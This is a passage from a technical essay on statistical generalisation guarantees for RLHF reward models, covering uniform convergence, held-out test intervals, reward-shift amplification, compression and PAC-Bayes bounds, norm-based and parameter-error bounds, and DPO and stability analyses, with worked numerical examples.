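Training points then have margins of about 9. The noise in a new point is almost unrelated to the stored traces, so the point has a margin of about 1 and is classified correctly. If we reverse the noise in every training point, the margins become 1 − 8 = −7 and the same classifier gets every point wrong. The reversed dataset is just as likely as the original. So for almost any dataset, the restricted class contains a classifier that is nearly perfect on new data but wrong on every point in that dataset. A two-sided bound has to be at least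 as large as the difference between these two error rates.

This result does not directly undermine the likelihood confidence set, because the set excludes functions that fit the data badly, such as a classifier that is wrong on every training point. The functions that matter for the set are those that fit the data well but perform badly elsewhere. The result is more relevant to bounds like that of Luo and colleagues, which limits the gap between training and expected log-likelihood for every network in the class.

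Restricting the confidence set to functions with a small test error would not help either, because we would need to know the true preferences to identify those functions.

Nagarajan and Kolter also tested two bounds that measure the size of the weights instead of counting parameters. They trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on images of handwritten digits, using one image per training step. With ten times as much data, test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but the bounds rose by a factor of at least 4.8 because the weights grew with the dataset. The problem was milder with larger batches. Parameter-counting bounds avoid it because the number of parameters stays fixed, so the bound shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size.

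They add that uniform convergence might still work when training includes explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, offer a different response, which is to apply it to a substitute for the learned function. Let h be the learned function and q the substitute, and write E for error on new data and Ê for error on the training data. On average over datasets,

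$$E(h)-\hat E(h) = \big[E(h)-E(q)\big]+\big[E(q)-\hat E(q)\big]+\big[\hat E(q)-\hat E(h)\big].$$

Uniform convergence is needed only for the middle term, and other methods can handle the rest.

Their main example is linear regression with more features than observations, where the learned function fits noisy data exactly. They prove that no class likely to contain this function has a useful uniform bound. They replace it with the function the same method would have learned from noise-free labels, and uniform convergence holds for that function under certain conditions on the features. The last term is then the average squared noise. In a second example, modelled on one of Nagarajan and Kolter's, discarding a few bits of information about the training data restores uniform convergence.

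For a reward model, the natural substitute would be a network trained on the true preference probabilities instead of individual choices. Nobody observes those probabilities, but the proof only requires that they exist. The hard part would be bounding the difference between this network's scores and the trained model's, which Negrea and colleagues do only for much simpler learners.

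## Guarantees that do not count every parameter

The union bound needs a covering number because the trained function depends on the data. If a developer sets some comparisons aside until training has finished, the function cannot depend on them, so a guarantee for a single function is enough. Other guarantees allow training on every comparison but replace the size of the whole class with something smaller, such as the number of bits needed to describe the trained model.

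### Testing one finished model

Let a finished reward model rank m held-out comparisons, and record 1 each time it agrees with the human choice and 0 each time it does not. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m independent numbers between 0 and 1 differs from its expected value by t or more with probability at most 2exp(−2mt²). Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\log 40}{2m}}.$$

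For 3,000 comparisons, t is 0.025, so the measured accuracy is within 2.5 percentage points of the true accuracy at 95% confidence. For 300,000 comparisons, it is within 0.25 percentage points. The class has one member, so the log covering number is log 1 = 0, and the size of the network does not affect these margins.

The same inequality applies to the log-likelihood. With R = 4, the log-likelihood of one comparison varies by at most 4 nats, so 3,000 comparisons determine its average to within 0.1 nats. This precision is enough to show that a model with a measured loss of 0.55 is better than the constant reward, whose loss is 0.69. For the same 8-billion-parameter network, Luo and colleagues' theorem gave an error of about 16,000 nats from 300,000 comparisons.

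One reward model scored 84% on RewardBench, but only 53% after training on random labels. A test of 3,000 comparisons is easily large enough to detect that difference. Across seven benchmarks, Liu and colleagues' models averaged 77.8 with 4 billion parameters and 79.3 with 8 billion. On a single benchmark of 3,000 comparisons, that 1.5-point gap would be smaller than either model's margin of error. Looking only at the comparisons on which the two models disagree would give a more sensitive test.

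Public benchmarks also get reused. If someone tests 1,000 models on the same 3,000 comparisons and reports the best, the union bound adds a log 1,000 term and the margin grows to 4.2 points. This assumes that nobody revised a model after seeing its score. Repeated prompts also widen the margin. If the 3,000 comparisons come from only 500 independent prompts, the safe value of m is 500, and the margin for a single model is 6.1 points.

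### A confidence set from held-out data

The interval describes one trained model, whereas pessimistic policy choice needs a set of reward functions. Held-out data can provide one. Let r̂ be the trained model and r\* the true reward function. Since r̂ does not depend on the held-out comparisons, the likelihood-ratio bound for a single fixed function applies to it, with no union bound:

$$P\big(\ell(r^*) \le \ell(\hat r) - \log(1/\delta)\big) \le \delta.$$

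With probability at least 1 − δ, the true reward function r\* is in the set of reward functions whose held-out log-likelihood is at most log(1/δ) below the trained model's. At δ = 0.05 this margin is 3.0 nats, compared with 8.9 × 10¹⁰ nats from counting the stored bits of an 8-billion-parameter network. If the trained model has an average loss of 0.55 nats on 3,000 held-out comparisons, the log-likelihood of a constant reward is about 430 nats lower, so the set excludes it.

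But the set is still too wide to be useful for new responses. A network that memorises the 3,000 held-out choices fits them better than the trained model does, so it is in the set whatever scores it gives elsewhere. The argument for a radius of zero also applies here, so two members can disagree about a new pair by the full 2R. Removing the capacity term from the radius tightens the proof but does not make up for the missing data.

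### Optimising a policy against the model

The held-out interval applies to comparisons like those in the test set. RLHF then trains a policy to write responses that the reward model scores highly, and these may be quite different from the responses in the test set.

If a reward model greatly overrates one response in 1,000, a test of 3,000 comparisons (6,000 responses) will contain about six overrated responses, which lower accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. But a policy that generates 1,000 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one will return an overrated response about 63% of the time.

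Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the damage. Let D be the distribution of prompts and responses behind the reward model's training data, and D_π the distribution under the new policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, the error in the policy's expected reward is at most

$$\sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\pi\,\|\,D)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D\big[(r-r^*)^2\big]}.$$

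The first factor is an amplification factor, and the second is the root-mean-square error on the training distribution. The quantity 1 + χ² is the average over D of the squared ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under D.

If the policy samples 16 responses from D and keeps the best, the amplification factor is at most 2.9. A root-mean-square error of 0.1 allows an error of up to 0.29 in expected reward, which is still informative. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from D. If the squared ratio averages 1.1 for each token, it averages 1.1²⁰⁰ over a response of 200 tokens, and the amplification factor is about 14,000. The error bound is then about 1,400, which is uninformative because the reward cannot exceed 1. If the policy writes anything that D never produces, the factor is infinite.

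The bound is tight when the reward model's errors are largest on the responses whose probability the policy has raised the most. This is realistic, because optimisation favours overrated responses. Tang and colleagues also point out that the second factor usually can't be measured directly from comparisons, since nobody observes the true reward.

The remedy is to freeze the new policy, sample responses from it and ask people to compare them. Another 3,000 comparisons are enough to estimate the reward model's accuracy on that policy's responses to within 2.5 percentage points. If people instead compare the policy's responses with those of the reference policy, 3,000 comparisons are enough to estimate the win rate equally precisely, without using the reward model. Both results apply only until the next round of optimisation.

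A reward model that is accurate on the relevant responses may still not be useful in training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a policy improves slowly when the reward model gives similar scores to the responses the policy is likely to write. Their lower bound on training time scales inversely with the cube root of the variance of those scores. Dividing every score by 1,000 leaves the rankings unchanged, but it divides the variance by a million and multiplies the bound by 100.

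They also prove that, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the link between reward variance and training speed. In some, a learned reward model worked better than the true reward because its scores were more spread out.

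### Paying for the description

A different approach keeps all 300,000 comparisons for training but no longer treats all functions in the class equally. Before looking at the data, we fix a code that assigns each possible model its own string of bits, with no string forming the start of another. A model whose string has C bits gets a weight of 2^−C. For any such code, the weights add up to at most 1.

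The ordinary union bound gives each of M models an equal share, δ/M, of the permitted failure probability. Here each model gets a share of δ2^−C instead. For a single model, the chance that its training accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to the model's share gives

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{C\log 2+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{C\log 2}{2n}}.$$

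With n = 300,000, a penalty of ten points of accuracy allows

$$C = \frac{2n\,t^2}{\log 2} = \frac{600{,}000\times 0.01}{0.693} \approx 8{,}660\text{ bits},$$

or about 1.1 kilobytes. With 40,000 comparisons the budget is 144 bytes, and with 26 million it is 94 kilobytes.

Storing every weight of an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits gives a penalty of 385, far above 1, the most that accuracy can be off by. The pretrained weights add nothing to the penalty if they were fixed before the comparisons arrived, because the decoder can already have a copy, so only the changes to them count. Limiting which weights may change shrinks the class of possible models, but an adapter with 550,000 16-bit weights still has a penalty of 3.2.

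The bound does not restrict the training procedure. A developer can search with a huge network, because the bound depends on the length of the final model's description rather than the memorisation capacity of the full class. The trained model must still compress well, and a network that had memorised 300,000 coin flips could not be compressed to a kilobyte.

PAC-Bayes bounds generalize this approach. The developer fixes a probability distribution over networks, called the prior, before seeing the data, and training produces a second distribution. The penalty contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which measures how far training has moved from the prior. If training picks a single network with prior probability 2^−C, the divergence is C log 2, as above.

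A compression bound covers every model with a short description at once, although in practice it is computed for a single compressed model. A pessimistic method that searched only among models with short descriptions would have to assume that the true reward function was one of them.

### Language models with bounds below the trivial range

Researchers first obtained useful compression bounds for image networks. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) extended them to transformers that predict text. Lotfi and colleagues observe that networks favour correct labels even though they can fit random ones, and that a well-chosen prior takes advantage of this. They also note that a prior works in a simple bound for one deterministic model, without a second distribution.

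*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies the idea to a language model with 4 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code with unit tests. It uses no learned reward model, and the bound concerns the language model's accuracy on new tasks.

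The model samples its answers at random, so its score on a prompt varies between attempts. Zhu and colleagues handle this by drawing the random numbers in advance. At each step, they add a random number to each token's adjusted score and choose the token with the highest total. With the right distribution of random numbers, this gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. The answer is now a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the model, so the compression argument applies.

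To get a short description, they first train a teacher model with a standard adapter. A student model with a much smaller adapter then generates its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provide feedback on every token. The student's adapter has 16 trainable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, 3,984 in all. A fixed procedure spreads each set of 16 over a full weight matrix. Finally, they round every trainable number to one of five levels and compress the result.

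The penalties below come from putting their description lengths into their formula at 95% confidence. They include 2.2 points for measuring training accuracy on a sample of 4,096 prompts, with 64 answers to each.

| Task | Training prompts | Description (bits) | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
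| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

These agree with the gaps of 6 to 11 points that Zhu and colleagues report between the student's accuracy and the guaranteed minimum. In all four areas, the guaranteed minimum is 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy. The students keep 84% to 97% of their teachers' performance.

The extreme compression is necessary because, with the smallest standard adapter, the bound for the same model was vacuous at every level of rounding. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), a summary of the same work, describes that adapter as more than 500 times too large for a penalty of about ten points. Training the small adapter without a teacher lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 15% on average.

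If a reward model's adapter compressed equally well, the penalty with 300,000 comparisons would be between 6.3 and 9.6 points. A training accuracy of 80% would then guarantee at least 70% accuracy on new comparisons from the same distribution. The proof would be simpler because reward scores involve no sampling. Zhu and colleagues do not test whether 3,984 coarse numbers are enough for a good reward model.

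In *VeriBound*, Rahman and Alsharari (2026) apply PAC-Bayes bounds to process reward models, which score individual steps of a chain of reasoning. Formal verification tools label the steps as right or wrong, so the setting differs from learning from human comparisons.

A held-out test gives a tighter guarantee than compression. Zhu and colleagues prove a version for fresh prompts that does not depend on description length. With 4,096 prompts and 64 answers to each, the penalty is 2.4 points instead of 6 to 11. But the compression bound allows every prompt to be used for training, and it helps explain why the model generalises, since everything the student learned fits into less than a kilobyte.

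The compression bound fails if the model is used on tasks unlike its training prompts, and the held-out version covers only the distribution that supplied the fresh prompts. Zhu and colleagues tested each student on the other three areas, for twelve pairings in total. In three of them, the guaranteed accuracy was no better than the original model's.

### Limiting the size of the weights

Norm-based bounds replace the number of parameters with measures of how large the weights are. One common measure is the spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If no layer stretches its input much, the network cannot produce sharply different outputs for similar inputs, even if it has billions of weights.

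In many of these bounds, the penalty is roughly the product of the layers' stretching factors divided by √n, multiplied by terms for the size of the inputs and the margin by which the model separates the two responses. If those terms equal 1, the model has 32 layers and n = 300,000, the penalty is 0.04 when every layer stretches by at most 1.1, about 790 when the limit is 1.5, and nearly 8 million when it is 2. The penalty stays below 1 only if the typical factor is under 1.22. A transformer layer adds its output to its input, so it can easily stretch some vectors by more than that, although normalisation complicates the calculation.

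Zhu and colleagues remark that the large spectral norms of practical networks often make norm-based bounds vacuous. They give no figures for transformers with billions of parameters, and it is unclear whether anyone has evaluated such a bound for a reward model of that size. Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments are also discouraging, because the norms in their small networks grew with dataset size.

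A norm-based bound can in principle provide a log covering number for a confidence set, as long as the true reward function comes from a network whose weights satisfy the same limits. A developer can't establish that condition just by measuring the norms of a finished network, because those measurements describe only that network.

### Measuring the error in the parameters

In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid covering numbers by bounding the distance between the trained parameters and the true ones. They say the bound does not restrict the complexity of the class, although it still includes the number of parameters, W.

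For linear rewards, their result limits the root-mean-square error in reward differences on the observed comparisons to

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{W+2\sqrt{W\log(2/\delta)}+2\log(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where κ is again the reciprocal of the smallest slope of the logistic function, 56.6 when R = 4. With 20 weights and 300,000 comparisons, this is 0.69. The likelihood bound gave 2.7 for a linear model of the same size, though for new comparisons. With 8 billion weights, the formula gives about 9,200, when the largest possible error is 8.

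For nonlinear rewards, Chen and colleagues also assume that the reward and its first and second derivatives with respect to the parameters are bounded, and that the second derivatives change smoothly. The true parameters must lie in the allowed region, which must be small enough, and n must exceed a threshold that the theorem does not specify.

The most restrictive condition concerns the gradient of each comparison's reward difference with respect to the parameters. The outer product of this gradient with itself, averaged over the dataset, is a matrix whose smallest eigenvalue, α, must be positive. This means that a small change to the parameters in any direction changes the reward difference for at least one comparison. Chen and colleagues write, "If α = 0, then, the given bound is empty."

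Each comparison contributes a matrix of rank one, so 300,000 comparisons cannot produce a matrix of rank higher than 300,000. With 8 billion parameters, α is therefore exactly zero. For a transformer, α would stay zero even with more comparisons, because the symmetry between query and key weights lets some parameters change without affecting any score.

When α is positive, the theorem gives a set of reward functions. Chen and colleagues prove a second version that uses only the trained parameters and the data. This version places the true parameters inside an ellipsoid around the trained ones. If α is zero, the ellipsoid is infinitely long in at least one direction.

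The experiment used a reward model with 84 parameters for a simulated running robot. The model's output layer had no constant, because a constant would cancel in every comparison and make α zero. After 100 comparisons, the model ranked 73% of pairs correctly. Adding 50 comparisons chosen at random raised this to 77%, while adding 50 chosen to increase α raised it to 96%. The condition on α is therefore a useful guide to collecting data for a small model, even though a transformer cannot satisfy it.

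### Following the training procedure

Two other analyses use properties of training instead of the capacity of the class. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2024) studies direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The language model's probabilities, relative to those of the original model, serve as an implicit reward.

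They assume that the prompts fall into K pairs of clusters, one pair for each human value, with Q training examples in each cluster. The total is n = 2KQ. After a limited amount of training, the share of new examples that the model ranks wrongly is at most

$$2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}.$$

The result uses the separation of the clusters instead of a capacity measure, and it applies to one trained model. With n = 300,000 and ten values, Q is 15,000 and the bound is about 10⁻¹³⁵. The bound rises to 0.07 with 150 values and is vacuous with 200.

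These figures depend on very strong assumptions. The network's internal vectors are fixed, and training changes only the last layer. The clusters are Gaussian, and their centres point in perpendicular directions. All examples in a cluster have the same preferred and rejected responses, so the labels contain no disagreement. The spread of each cluster must also shrink as Q grows. If each value shifts the cluster centres by a distance of 1, the standard deviation in each coordinate can be at most 0.00026 at Q = 15,000.

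The theorem's guarantee can also fail, with a stated probability of at most 8KQ^(9/4)e^(−s), where s is the smaller of Q^(3/4)/256 and √Q times an unspecified constant. With ten values and Q = 15,000, this bound is at least a billion, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that size. Even if the constant is large enough not to matter, it takes about 3.7 million comparisons to bring the bound below 5%. Im and Li's example, in which ten values need about 875 examples each, is based only on the error formula.

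*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained policy's performance on any prompt can change when one training example is replaced. If no single example matters much, performance on the training prompts must be close to performance on new ones. The paper's bound on the policy's shortfall is of order one over the square root of the number of prompts, or about 0.002 for 300,000 prompts, ignoring constants and logarithms. Stochastic gradient training adds a term that shrinks as one over the eighth root of the number of steps, which is still about 0.18 after a million steps.

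One guarantee applies when the reward is a linear function of fixed features and the training prompts cover nearly all the directions in which those features vary. Under a stronger coverage assumption, training provably recovers the true parameters exactly if there are enough prompts. For 4,096 features with vectors of length at most 1, the formula requires at least 2 × 10¹⁴ prompts.

The analysis again concerns one trained policy. Li and colleagues also assume that training has access to the true rewards, so their bound does not cover the errors of a reward model learned from comparisons.
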